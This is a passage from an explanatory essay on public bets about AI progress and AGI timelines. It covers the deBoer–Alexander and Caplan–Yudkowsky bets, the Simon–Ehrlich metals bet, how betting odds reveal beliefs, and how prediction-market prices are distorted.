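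Many readers told him that the 18% unemployment limit was too high for him to be taking any risk. He answered in a comment on Kling's essay that AI companies were predicting enormous job losses, and that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. A lower limit could have made him lose because of a pandemic or a financial crisis. Even these limits leave some of that risk, because the conditions apply regardless of what causes a change.

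DeBoer needs all 17 conditions to hold, which works against him. If each had a 97% chance and they were independent, he would win only about 60% of the time. The conditions are closely connected, since a collapse in employment would probably break several at once, but one is much more likely to fail than the rest. Official statistics divide jobs into many small categories, and Kling thinks deBoer was rash to promise that none would lose half its workers. A category could shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 without anyone outside it noticing. DeBoer could have avoided this risk by counting only categories above a minimum size.

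Kling, an economist, gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. At even odds, the bet is worth an average of $1,000 to deBoer. But Kling expects many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years, so he thinks deBoer could win the bet and still be wrong about AI.

Alexander turned down the three-year term for a similar reason. According to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he replied that his median estimate for AGI was the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few more years. He was willing to make the same bet for 2036. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that deBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. They had not agreed on terms by 18 February.

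The accusation fits some of the people deBoer was annoyed with better than it fits Alexander. The day before the offer, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. A bet ending in 2029 would leave at least 18 months after that deadline for the effects to appear in the statistics. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also made dramatic near-term predictions. Alexander had not predicted that the economy would be unrecognisable by early 2029, so refusing to bet on it was consistent with his beliefs.

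In June 2026, he estimated on Astral Codex Ten that there was a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, and a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of that. Companies would first have to adopt it and get past regulation, although a very capable AI might speed this up by organising its own introduction. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of AI doing half of all knowledge work by February 2029 is no more than about 6%.

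Interpolating between his figures gives only about a 20% chance by 2036. Alexander needs just one of the 17 limits to be broken. If he needed half of knowledge work to be automated, that chance would make even the longer bet look poor for him at even odds. Early AGI might come with fast adoption, which would raise both figures.

### How the different criteria have worked

Bets on benchmarks have produced quick and fairly clear results. Barnett and Besiroglu gave up within two years on bets that had four and eight years to run, and they could see they were losing without a panel's ruling. But such bets depend on knowing how hard each benchmark is, and both men, though well informed, misjudged nearly all of theirs. Progress on the tests also came without the economic changes that Barnett had doubted. He would have won a bet that unemployment would stay low until 2026, and that bet would have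 tested the belief he cared about most.

Tasks with human judges come closer to what people mean by general intelligence. A judge can see that an obituary is dull or that a program works only in a demonstration, which an automatic score might miss. But the bettors have to trust judges who may not have been chosen yet, and Alexander's pictures show that people can disagree about the result of even a simple-looking task. Marcus and Brundage's judges can also take months, so the result of that bet may not come until well into 2028.

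Betting on economic statistics avoids arguments about what counts as intelligent, and neither side can easily influence the figures. However, they respond slowly, so such a bet tests how quickly companies adopt AI as well as what it can do. Some figures are also published late. The US Census Bureau usually publishes its main measure of income inequality in September for the previous year, so on 14 February 2029, the date DeBoer set for settling the bet, the latest figure would describe 2027. A sharp rise in inequality during 2028 could therefore come too late to affect the result.

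## What does a public bet show?

A public bet shows that two people have defined exactly what they disagree about. It is weaker evidence of how strongly either of them believes their own position, and the result of a single bet rarely settles who understands the subject better.

### The case for betting

Robin Hanson, who later became an economist at George Mason University, wanted scientists to bet on their theories. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990), he complained that universities reward academics for telling a good story instead of for being right. He proposed "idea futures", markets in which anyone could bet on how a scientific question would turn out. Academics would back their claims with at least token bets, and the public could look up how well each had done.

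One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift seemed impossible to other scientists when he published it in 1915. Suppose Wegener had offered to risk $1 to win $4. Opponents who ridiculed him would have had to bet against him or accept, by declining, that he had at least a 20% chance of being right.

Alex Tabarrok, a colleague of Hanson's, made a shorter argument for betting during the 2012 US presidential election. The forecaster Nate Silver had given Barack Obama roughly a 74% chance of winning, and the television host Joe Scarborough, who thought the race was 50-50, called Silver a joke. Silver offered Scarborough a $1,000 bet for charity and later raised it to $2,000, according to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which carried Silver's blog, disapproved of the offer, but Tabarrok defended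 it in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He argued that betting costs people who talk nonsense more than it costs people who know their subject, so a willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet Barnett that AI would not earn A's on his exams, has made betting part of his work. In *What's In the Name*, he recommends public bets as a way to make vague statements precise. He also thinks people should promise to bet on whatever they say in public or else take it back.

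Between them, the three economists claim that betting makes people define their terms, makes exaggeration expensive, leaves a record, and gets people who are wrong to back down.

### Agreeing on the question

The claim about definitions holds up best. In June 2026, a challenge on Astral Codex Ten started a useful argument, whether or not anyone went on to bet. Scott Alexander had given AGI a 25% chance by 2027, and a reader challenged him to bet on it. The reader reasoned that AGI by 2027 should mean collapsing employment in knowledge work by the end of that year, and offered odds at which Alexander would risk $1,000 to win $3,000. Other readers objected that companies take years to adopt a technology, so AI might be able to do a job long before it replaced the people doing it. Another asked what counts as knowledge work and what it means to "replace" a worker.

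The challenge was unfair because, at those odds, Alexander would only have expected to break even on AGI itself, and his estimates put the chance of mass automation of knowledge work by then much lower, at about 6% or less. His expected loss on the jobs bet would have been at least $750.

A precisely worded bet can still test the wrong question. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large member country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but did not formally leave until 31 January 2020, so he won by a month. He clearly won under the bet's wording, but a reader of his blog, Bet On It, asked whether he had won only because the process dragged on. Another reader recalled that his opponent had expected the whole union to fall apart, and on that broader question Caplan was right by a much wider margin. Someone who knew only the result of the bet could not tell whether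 Caplan had understood European politics well or had narrowly avoided losing.

### What accepted odds reveal

The odds a bettor accepts set a minimum for their confidence, and that minimum is very high for some of the bets listed in Caplan (2016). Caplan risked $200 to win $1 that Ron Paul, a congressman with libertarian views, would not become the next president, which makes sense only for someone at least 99.5% sure. An even-odds bet, like the one between Kapor and Kurzweil, shows only that one man puts the probability of the predicted event above 50% and the other puts it below.

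Tabarrok suggested a better way to find out what someone believes. He pointed out that Silver should be willing to take either side of a bet at the odds his model implied. Someone who will bet either way at four to one must think the chance is close to 80%, because otherwise they would expect to lose money on one of the two bets.

But Tabarrok also suggested tossing a coin to choose the side, which removes the penalty for exaggerating. A forecaster might believe Obama has an 80% chance but say 90% to sound impressive. At those odds, a contract that pays $100 if Obama wins costs $90, though the forecaster thinks it is worth $80. If the coin makes him buy the contract, he expects to lose $10, and if it makes him sell, he expects to gain $10, so on average exaggerating costs him nothing. If a critic chose the side, he would expect to lose $10, because anyone who thought 90% was too high would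 sell him the contract. A forecaster who wants to prove his honesty should therefore let his critics choose the side.

The penalty also has to be large enough to matter. Suppose a pundit thinks AGI by 2029 has a 30% chance, tells everyone it is certain, and bets $100 on it at even odds. She expects to lose $40. If the publicity is worth $500 to her, she still expects to come out $460 ahead, so the bet rewards the exaggeration it was meant to tax. A reader on Econlib (2016), the economics site where Caplan used to blog, doubted that Caplan's outstanding bets even came to $1,000 and called them a pittance beside his salary. This is a little unfair to Caplan, who has built his reputation on his betting record and would damage it by losing. For someone without such a record, a small bet is a cheap way to look sincere. Giving the money to charity weakens the penalty further, unless the bettor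 dislikes the other side's cause.

Some people have a good reason to bet against their own beliefs. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* repeats the economist Noah Smith's argument that a bet can work as insurance. A programmer might think AI has only a 25% chance of taking her job by 2029, yet bet at even odds that it will, because she would get the winnings when she needed them. Homeowners insure against fires they don't expect for the same reason. Tabarrok answers in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that most bets are too unusual to offset someone's other financial risks. For example, he once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, and such a bet is hard to use as insurance.

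Smith's objection applies more strongly to bets on AI than to that one, since many people's incomes depend on what AI can do. But $1,000 is poor insurance against losing a career, so hedging probably explains few of the bets people have made.

### Why someone might refuse

In December 2024, Scott Sumner, another economist, explained on Econlib why he doesn't bet. Small sums would not change his life, and he would rather watch old Japanese films than chase strangers for $50. He feels bad when he loses, and also when he wins money from a friend. If he won a bet against someone famous, his critics would pester him to take more bets, many of them too vague to settle. He would want to consult his wife before making a large bet, and she would not enjoy seeing him lose thousands of dollars.

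One of Sumner's reasons is that he knows he would pay if he lost, but doesn't know whether a stranger would. If a stranger has an 80% chance of paying, Sumner would have to be 56% sure of winning, rather than 50%, to break even on an even-money bet.

His other reason is aversion to risk. Suppose someone with $100,000 cares about proportional changes in her wealth, so that halving it hurts as much as doubling it helps. She would need to be at least 63% sure of winning to bet $50,000 at even odds, but only slightly more than 50% sure to bet $1,000. Risk is therefore a good reason to refuse to bet half one's savings but a poor reason to refuse a small bet. Sumner's complaint about the nuisance is more convincing for small bets.

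Other people can't bet even if they want to. Hanson wrote in 1990 that betting markets on scientific questions appeared to be legal only in Great Britain. An editor at the *New York Times* did not want betting to become newsroom practice. A person might also accept the odds but distrust the judge, which is a serious worry when the judge must decide whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

A reader on Econlib raised a good objection to people who refuse bets too readily. If they aren't confident enough to risk a tiny part of their wealth on a claim, they shouldn't be confident enough to use it to justify restricting other people's freedom. This applies to anyone who wants a law passed because of an AI timeline. But such a person might answer that a 10% chance of disaster justifies the law. They should then refuse an even-odds bet on disaster but accept one at long enough odds.

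Tyler Cowen, who writes *Marginal Revolution* with Tabarrok, objects to making people bet. He fears that it would be a tax on ideas, and suggests that people's investments are their real bets. Caplan replies in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax*, on Bet On It, that the tax falls only on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when criticised. He adds that an investment portfolio bundles many questions. On Econlib, he gives the example of someone who predicts that unemployment will fall to 4%. Share prices might already reflect that, so the person could be right and still have no reason to buy shares.

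Caplan is more persuasive about investments, but his answer on the tax depends on listeners being patient enough to distinguish an early thought from a settled claim. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, mostly agrees with Tabarrok but worries that an expectation to bet could push people towards conventional opinions. He adds that a writer as well known as Cowen would receive an exhausting number of challenges. Refusing a bet is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. The evidence is stronger when the stake is small, the odds are generous by the person's own figures, and both sides already accept the judge.

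### What one result proves

The result of a bet supports whichever view gave it the higher probability, and the ratio between the two probabilities determines how strongly. Suppose one person gives AGI by the end of 2029 a 90% chance and another gives it 20%. If AGI arrives by then, the odds in favour of the first view over the second rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If it doesn't, those odds fall by a factor of 8, because the first person gave that outcome a 10% chance and the second gave it 80%.

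The last two columns show how confident an observer should be in the first view afterwards, if she initially trusted both views equally and considered no others.

| First view | Second view | Change in the odds if AGI arrives | Change in the odds if it doesn't | Confidence in the first view if AGI arrives | Confidence in the first view if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | × 1.2 | ÷ 1.2 | 55% | 45% |
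| 90% | 20% | × 4.5 | ÷ 8 | 82% | 11% |
| 99% | 20% | × 5 | ÷ 80 | 83% | 1% |

The people in the first row disagree enough to bet sensibly at even odds, but the result would hardly help an observer choose between them. The first person would need to win eight such bets in a row, on unrelated questions, to gain as much credibility as the 90% forecaster gains by winning one.

The last row shows that saying 99% instead of 90% earns almost no extra credit if AGI arrives, but makes the penalty ten times as large if it doesn't. Kurzweil therefore risks a large penalty by saying "definitely", if people hold him to it.

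An observer who starts with a strong opinion will also change her mind less. If she gives the 90% view only a one in ten chance of being the better one, AGI's arrival would raise that chance to one in three. She would still prefer the sceptic's view, but much less firmly.

This calculation requires both people's probabilities, which a bet alone does not reveal. Kapor and Kurzweil could be in the first row or the last. Whoever wins their bet, people will disagree about how much it proves, partly because neither man wrote down a probability in 2002.

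### Simon, Ehrlich and the price of metals

The best-known bet between two academics had a clear result that proved less than people thought. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make natural resources scarcer and more expensive. The economist Julian Simon expected people to respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes, so that prices would not rise in the long run. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each.

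The loser would pay the change in the value of this $1,000 basket between September 1980 and September 1990, after inflation. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill*, reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the time, and the decade the two men chose was among the 15 worst of the 98 periods for him. According to Paul Kedrosky's figures in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon would have won eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s but only four of the ten starting in the 1990s.

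Pooley and Tupy (2020) defended Simon in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined*. They compared metal prices with hourly pay instead of consumer prices, and counted how often each man would have won. The original bet would have been cancelled if the United States was at war on the settlement date, so they did a second count without the periods that ended in war years. Their article, which HumanProgress republished, gives both results.

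| Study | Periods | Prices compared with | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 98 of ten years, 1900–2007 | Consumer prices | 39% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 83 of 25 years, 1900–2007 | Consumer prices | 41% |
| Pooley and Tupy | 110 of ten years, 1900–2019 | Hourly pay | 54% |
| Pooley and Tupy | 73 of ten years, without war years | Hourly pay | 70% |

It is reasonable to ask whether an hour's pay buys more copper, but Ehrlich did not bet on that. Pay has risen much faster than consumer prices over the long run, so measuring prices against pay favours Simon. All these percentages are also less reliable than they look, because the periods overlap. A bet from 1980 to 1990 shares nine of its ten years with one from 1981 to 1991. Kiel and colleagues' 98 periods cover only about ten separate decades, and six wins out of ten would not be strong evidence for either man.

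Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) looked at each metal separately and found a roughly even split between Simon and Ehrlich. Its author, Hannah Ritchie, argues that ten years was too short a test because both men's theories were about the long run, and a war or recession can move metal prices for years. She still sides with Simon. Prices of the five metals have changed little since 1900, although the world now produces about 40 times as much copper each year and 250 times as much nickel.

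That long record is better evidence for Simon's view than the cheque was. If Simon had given prices a 60% chance of falling over the decade, and Ehrlich had given them 40%, the result should have raised the odds that Simon's view was right by only half. Bets on AI have the same weakness. A company might delay a release from December 2029 to March 2030, which would change who wins a bet but hardly affect whose theory of AI progress was better.

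### Records of bets and records of forecasts

Caplan accepts that one bet proves little. On Econlib (2017), he compares a single win to winning one tennis match, and a long betting record to a player's ranking. By then he had won 14 bets out of 14. The chance of a perfect record would have been about one in 16,000 if each bet had been a coin toss, but almost one in two if he had picked bets he was 95% likely to win.

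A reader of the same post suggested counting money instead of wins, which is a better measure of how well someone bets. Someone who repeatedly risks $10 to win $90 on events with a 20% chance will lose four times out of five but gain an average of $10 a bet. Someone who repeatedly risks $200 to win $1 on events with a 99% chance will nearly always win but lose an average of about $1 a bet. Another reader pointed out that Caplan's bets covered many subjects, so his record showed less about his knowledge of any one of them than 14 wins on a single subject would have.

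Hanson's example of Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of long-term weather cycles, avoids both problems, because Corbyn bet repeatedly on one subject at odds that someone else had set. He placed about 25 bets a month on the weather with a bookmaker whose odds came from the official forecasters. Over six months he won 80% of them, with an average return of over 90% per bet. Even so, Hanson could only put the chance of such a result by luck at between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were. Beating the odds also doesn't show that Corbyn's theory was correct.

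Some people would rather see a record of calibrated predictions, meaning that events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. When Yadav asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how people arrive at their AI timelines, one commenter doubted that a willingness to bet could replace such a record. The commenter argued that people in some communities bet to gain status and attention, so it is impossible to tell what else a bet means. The commenter would have more confidence in a bet kept secret until it was over, or in someone who had repeatedly made money on AI in an anonymous prediction market.

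This objection is right that a forecasting record would be the best evidence, but most people who talk about AI timelines don't have one. Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI itself, because it has arrived at most once. Skill on other questions may not carry over to AGI, as the superforecasters' poor guess about the Mathematical Olympiad suggests. For someone without a record, a bet is better than nothing, but a published probability with reasons would be nearly as good, and it doesn't require an opponent. An opponent mainly adds careful scrutiny of the wording.

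Tabarrok considers Hanson's idea a success. In *Gambling Can Save Science* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), he describes how researchers tried to repeat 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science* after traders in a prediction market had bet on which results would hold up. The traders' bets predicted the outcomes very well. This is good evidence for letting many people trade on many questions that researchers will soon answer, but much weaker evidence for a bet between two people on one question that stays open for years.

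### Losing well

Bets sometimes get people to admit they were wrong, as Barnett did over his AI milestones. Other losers have rejected the result or not paid. In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace won £500 by showing a believer in a flat Earth that the surface of a canal was curved. The loser, John Hampden, never accepted the result and sent Wallace threats. More recently, two Russian physicists lost a $10,000 bet that the world would get cooler and did not pay. If a third party holds the stakes, as the Long Now Foundation does, the winner's side gets the money, but the loser may still not change his mind. Ehrlich paid promptly, but he and Simon could not agree on terms for a rematch.

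Cowen worries that winners celebrate too much, which makes the discussion worse. Caplan answers on Econlib (2013) by promising not to shame people who lose to him, because "a betting loser has far more honor" than people who engage in idle talk. He has a point, because if people ridicule losers but not those who are vague, staying vague is safest. Nobody learns anything from a pundit who says that AI will "change everything sooner than we think", because he can't be proved wrong.

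Barnett and Besiroglu deserve credit for writing down seven milestones that other people could check, but their mistake means they deserve less trust as judges of how hard a benchmark is. Someone who keeps making clear predictions and losing money on them is honest, but is still a bad forecaster.

### How to design a better bet

The odds of a bet should fall between the two bettors' probabilities, preferably about halfway. Suppose one person gives AGI by 2029 a 30% chance and another gives it 10%. At even odds, the first would refuse to bet on AGI, and both might wrongly conclude that they agree. If they set the break-even probability at 20%, so that the first risks $20 to win $80, each expects to gain $10. They should publish the 30% and the 10% along with the stakes, so that readers can interpret the result.

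Two people who disagree about AI timelines would learn more by betting on several milestones and settling each one separately. If one person gives each of five milestones a 60% chance and the other gives each 40%, a single success multiplies the odds that the first person is right by 1.5. Five unrelated successes multiply them by about 7.6. The gain is smaller if one new model could reach all five at once, so the milestones should be of different kinds, such as a benchmark, a task with human judges and an employment figure.

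Spreading a bet over several dates makes luck less important. Simon and Ehrlich could have settled a tenth of their bet every year, or compared average prices over several years at each end. Their payments already depended on the size of the price change, which also helps. For AI, bettors could meet once a year to restate their probabilities and check that the tests still measure what they intended. Barnett found out how easy many of the MATH problems were only after he had bet on them. A yearly review would have given both sides a chance to replace the test before anyone knew who would win.

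The bettors should name a judge at the start, with a substitute and a deadline for the decision. Hanson suggests letting judges award a percentage, so that a 70% verdict for one side would pay that side 70% of the pot. This would suit tasks such as writing a good obituary, where a system might succeed with most subjects and invent facts about the rest. He would also pay the judges out of the stakes, which gives bettors a reason to settle clear cases themselves.

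Finally, each person should write down why they expect to win and what they would stop believing if they lost. Ehrlich had written mostly about food supplies, and Ritchie finds it unclear why he agreed to bet on metals. If Ehrlich had needed to explain what a fall in tungsten prices would make him reconsider, he might have asked Simon for a different bet.

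## Can people bet on an event that may make money worth less?

In an ordinary bet, the loser pays after the result. This is useless to someone who bets on human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. It is also of little use to someone who expects AI to make everyone rich, because an extra $1,000 would matter much less to her by then.

The break-even formula can take account of this. Suppose a bettor risks *a* to win *b*, and a dollar is worth *v* times as much to her if the event happens as it is if it doesn't. Her break-even probability changes from *a*/(*a* + *b*) to

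*a*/(*a* + *vb*).

If a dollar would be worth a tenth as much after the event (*v* = 0.1), the probability at which an even-odds bet on the event breaks even rises from 50% to 91%. If money would be worth nothing, that probability is 100% at any odds, so the bet can't be made attractive and we can't infer anything about a person's beliefs from their refusal.

Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* shows the effect in both directions. Caplan owes Karnofsky $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky owes him $1,000. The loser pays once the result is clear, with the sum adjusted for inflation. If a dollar were worth the same to Karnofsky whether he won or lost, he would break even with a 17% chance of winning. That figure would rise to 44% if he expected to win only through a boom, and a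 dollar were worth a quarter as much to him then, and fall to 9% if he expected to win only through a collapse, and a dollar were worth twice as much.

A long wait for the payout also discourages people from betting. When Barnett and Besiroglu offered their bet on seven milestones, a reader complained that anyone who took the 2030 version would tie up money for eight years to earn 33%, which is under 4% a year even for someone certain to win. The reader expected an index fund to do better. Helm-Burger took the bet anyway because he wanted to show that he meant what he said. He expected the money to be usable because he was betting on frightening progress by 2030, not the end of the world.

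### Paying the pessimist first

The optimist can pay at the start of a bet on the end of the world. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. He also wins if somebody deliberately destroys the world with an AGI that obeys them. If Caplan dies, Yudkowsky owes the money to Caplan's heirs.

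Yudkowsky therefore gets some benefit from being right, but the terms say less about his beliefs than they seem to. Let *R* be the value in 2030, after inflation, of a dollar invested in 2017, and *q* his probability of doom. He receives money worth 100*R* by 2030 and expects to repay 200(1 − *q*), so he gains if

*q* > 1 − *R*/2.

| Yearly return after inflation | What $100 becomes in 13 years | Lowest chance of doom that justifies the bet |
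|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5% | $189 | 6% |
| 5.5% | $201 | none |

To take Yudkowsky's side, someone who could earn 5% a year would only need to put the chance of doom at about 6%. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without it.

Sumner, the economist who doesn't like betting, asked under Caplan's post whether the bet was anything more than a loan: "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" I think he is right about the money. Someone who borrows from a bank at 5% owes $189 if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't, so the bank is the better deal whatever he believes about AI. Caplan's side of the bet has the same weakness. If the world ended, his shares would be as worthless to him as Yudkowsky's promise,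 and he said he would gladly have given the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

Yudkowsky also stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one of them against AlphaGo, while Caplan kept winning, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival to exploit Caplan's luck.

Another reader described an older bet with Yudkowsky that avoids the problem of worthless money because it pays out only in a world that still has people in it. The reader paid him $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept only if he puts the chance of that combination below 1%. The bet also tests the belief he cared about, that such an AI would be fatal.

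Nobody else took Caplan's terms for years. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced that Greg Colbourn, who wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, had accepted $250 up front against a repayment of $500, adjusted for inflation, with the same deadline of 1 January 2030. Because the wait is shorter, accepting the bet implies a much stronger belief in doom. With less than four years to go, $250 invested at 5% would grow to at most $304, so by the same formula Colbourn needs to put the chance of doom at about 39% or more.

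### Ten thousand euros until the end of 2027

Colbourn had already made a far larger bet with Vasco Grilo. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) explains that Grilo had made most of his donations to AI safety, had come to doubt that they did much good, and wanted more money for animal welfare, so he looked for someone very worried about AI to bet against. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to be fatal once it arrived, while Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

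Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he names, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024.

Grilo assumed that shares would earn 5% a year after inflation, so €10,000 invested in them would grow to about €12,000 over the 3.67 years. To break even, he needed to expect to receive 60% of what Colbourn owed, and he expected 90%. Caplan had much less room for default in his first bet. At the same return, he needed to be 94% sure that Yudkowsky would pay in 2030.

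A person who expects to die soon has little reason to keep money for a debt, and so may default. One commenter on Grilo's post, who didn't share Colbourn's view, thought that a sincere believer should spend everything on preventing the disaster and deal with his reputation in the unlikely event that he survived. Grilo replied that the world at the end of 2027 would probably look about as dangerous as it did in 2024, so Colbourn would have no new reason to default. Colbourn objected to the commenter's suggestion, saying that burning shared resources for short-term gain had got people into this mess.

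Collateral would protect the lender, but Yudkowsky pointed out in the same debate that it defeats the purpose. If Colbourn has to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he has less to spend before the end than if he had never bet, and he could simply donate €10,000 of his own. The Long Now Foundation holds both sides' money in advance, so its bets are useless to a pessimist for the same reason, and they also lose the growth that Gwern calculated. A house would have been a good compromise, because Colbourn could have gone on using it. He looked into pledging his, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

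Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, called it a bad bet for Colbourn, who he said could have borrowed €10,000 at a high interest rate, given it to PauseAI, and repaid about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might go above 15%. Doubling in 3.67 years is about 21% a year on top of inflation. Even at 15% throughout, he would have owed about €16,700 on a crypto loan, so the loan looks cheaper than the bet, although it would have tied up his coins and exposed him to a fall in their price.

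Colbourn didn't really dispute this, because his main motive was publicity. He wanted to show how serious he was, and thought a smaller sum wouldn't have the same effect. He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger completely, and offered to bet up to $250,000. One commenter thought it slightly harmful to present a money-losing bet as a statement of belief when the real return is publicity. That criticism seems too harsh here, since Colbourn said openly what he was doing.

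The odds in Colbourn's bet are hard to interpret. By the formula above, he needed to put the chance of doom at 40% or more, and he gave roughly even odds that he would never have to repay. But he also expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double if the world survived. On that assumption, he would profit even if he thought doom was impossible. The bet is good evidence that Colbourn is worried, because he has staked a large sum on a public position, but it doesn't show how much of his willingness to bet came from fear of AI and how much from optimism about crypto.

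### Settling the bet every few years

In *Tamay's Shortform*, Besiroglu (2022) sketched a way to bet on distant events without waiting for them. Two people agree on odds for a claim such as AGI by 2040. After five years, each gives a current probability to an intermediary, who announces both at once. Either person can then end the bet, with a payment that depends on how far the average of the two new probabilities has moved from the original odds. If neither ends it, they repeat the process until they settle or the outcome is known. Besiroglu and Barnett offered two-year contracts of this kind to anyone who took their bet on milestones.

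Suppose two people both put the chance of AGI at 30%, and the believer pays $30 for a contract worth $100 if AGI arrives. Two years later she reports 60% and the sceptic reports 40%. The average is 50%, so the contract is now worth $50 and she gains $20. She gets the money before AGI arrives, so the bet can be useful even to a pessimist who expects money to be worth less afterwards.

She has an incentive to exaggerate. If she believes 60% but reports 90%, the average goes up by 15 points and she gains another $15. Besiroglu proposes that each of them must accept further bets, on either side, at the odds they report. The sceptic can then sell her a second contract for $90 that she thinks is worth only $60. If it is as large as the original, she expects to lose $30 on it, which is more than the $15 she gained. Exaggerating by *d* points gains her *d*/2 dollars on the original contract and loses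 her *d* dollars on an equally large second one, so the second must be more than half the size of the original to make exaggerating unprofitable.

MichaelStJules, a commenter, found a flaw that remains even if everyone is honest. Suppose the believer's estimate is 80% from the beginning and the sceptic's is 25%, and they again start the bet at 30%. If both report truthfully two years later, having learned nothing new about AI, the average is 52.5% and the sceptic must pay $22.50 because he accepted poor odds. Starting at the midpoint of their real beliefs would solve this, but each has a reason to conceal those beliefs while negotiating.

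Another commenter, Dagon, doubted that two stubborn people would converge on a question they can't test, and preferred to look for nearer events they disagree about. I agree where such events exist, because the result then depends on what happens rather than on what two people report. Besiroglu meant his procedure for people who can't find such events.

### When a market price is not a probability

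People can sell a prediction market contract before its deadline, so they don't have to wait for the event. Their stakes are still tied up in the meantime, which distorts the price.

A contract that pays $1 in three years if something impossible happens should cost nothing. If it trades at 11 cents, a sceptic can take the other side for 89 cents and be certain of receiving a dollar. But 89 cents in a deposit account at 4% a year would also grow to a dollar by then, so she has no reason to make the trade. An enthusiast can therefore hold the price at 11 cents without anyone correcting it.

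The same applies to events that are possible. Suppose a trader thinks the chance is *q* and could multiply their money by *R* elsewhere. They will buy "yes" only if it costs less than *q*/*R*, and "no" only if "yes" costs more than 1 − (1 − *q*)/*R*. At 4% a year for three years, *R* is 1.125.

| What traders believe | Prices at which none of them will trade |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 11 cents |
| 30% | 27 to 38 cents |
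| 50% | 44 to 56 cents |
| 90% | 80 to 91 cents |

If everyone agreed that AGI had a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, the price could be anywhere between 27 and 38 cents, so it is a poor way to tell a 30% forecast from a 35% one.

Paying interest on stakes narrows the gap. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a 2024 essay on a personal blog, reports that the broker Interactive Brokers pays interest on the current value of a position, at the US central bank's main rate minus half a percentage point. If positions earn 3.5% while deposits earn 4%, the 11-point gap shrinks to about 1.4 points. The essay still expresses doubt that such payments will attract many long-term forecasts. Readers of an AGI price on a real-money exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket need to know whether that market pays interest before they treat the price as a probability.

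Play money doesn't remove the problem, because traders can use it elsewhere too. A good Manifold trader who can increase her balance by 20% a year on short questions should ignore a three-year question until the error exceeds 42 points. That might help explain a market the essay mentions, where the probability of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 was once 30%. No winner could collect on extinction, so people must have been buying "yes" for some reason other than the payout, such as amusement or making a point.

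Thin trading makes pricing errors last longer. Suppose AGI by 2029 trades at 25%, and a sceptic is certain that it won't happen. Betting against it would earn her an attractive 10% a year, but if only $200 of "no" is available at that price, she makes just $67 over three years, and few professionals would bother to read the market's rules for that amount.

The rules for deciding whether AGI has arrived can also move the price. Suppose traders see a 20% chance of AGI in the strict sense, and a 15% chance that a lenient judge will declare AGI if it hasn't arrived. A contract that pays $1 if AGI is declared is then worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 32 cents. Reading that price as a forecast of strict AGI would overstate the traders' estimate by 12 percentage points.

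Manifold's *Peer bets*, a proposal for a new feature, lists AGI among the questions that are otherwise hard to price. Two users would bet directly with each other, and a loser who hadn't paid within a week would appear on a public "Wall Of Shame". No money would be tied up, but Manifold would not guarantee the debt, so the bettors would have to trust each other to pay, as Grilo has to trust Colbourn.

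### Interest rates as evidence about timelines

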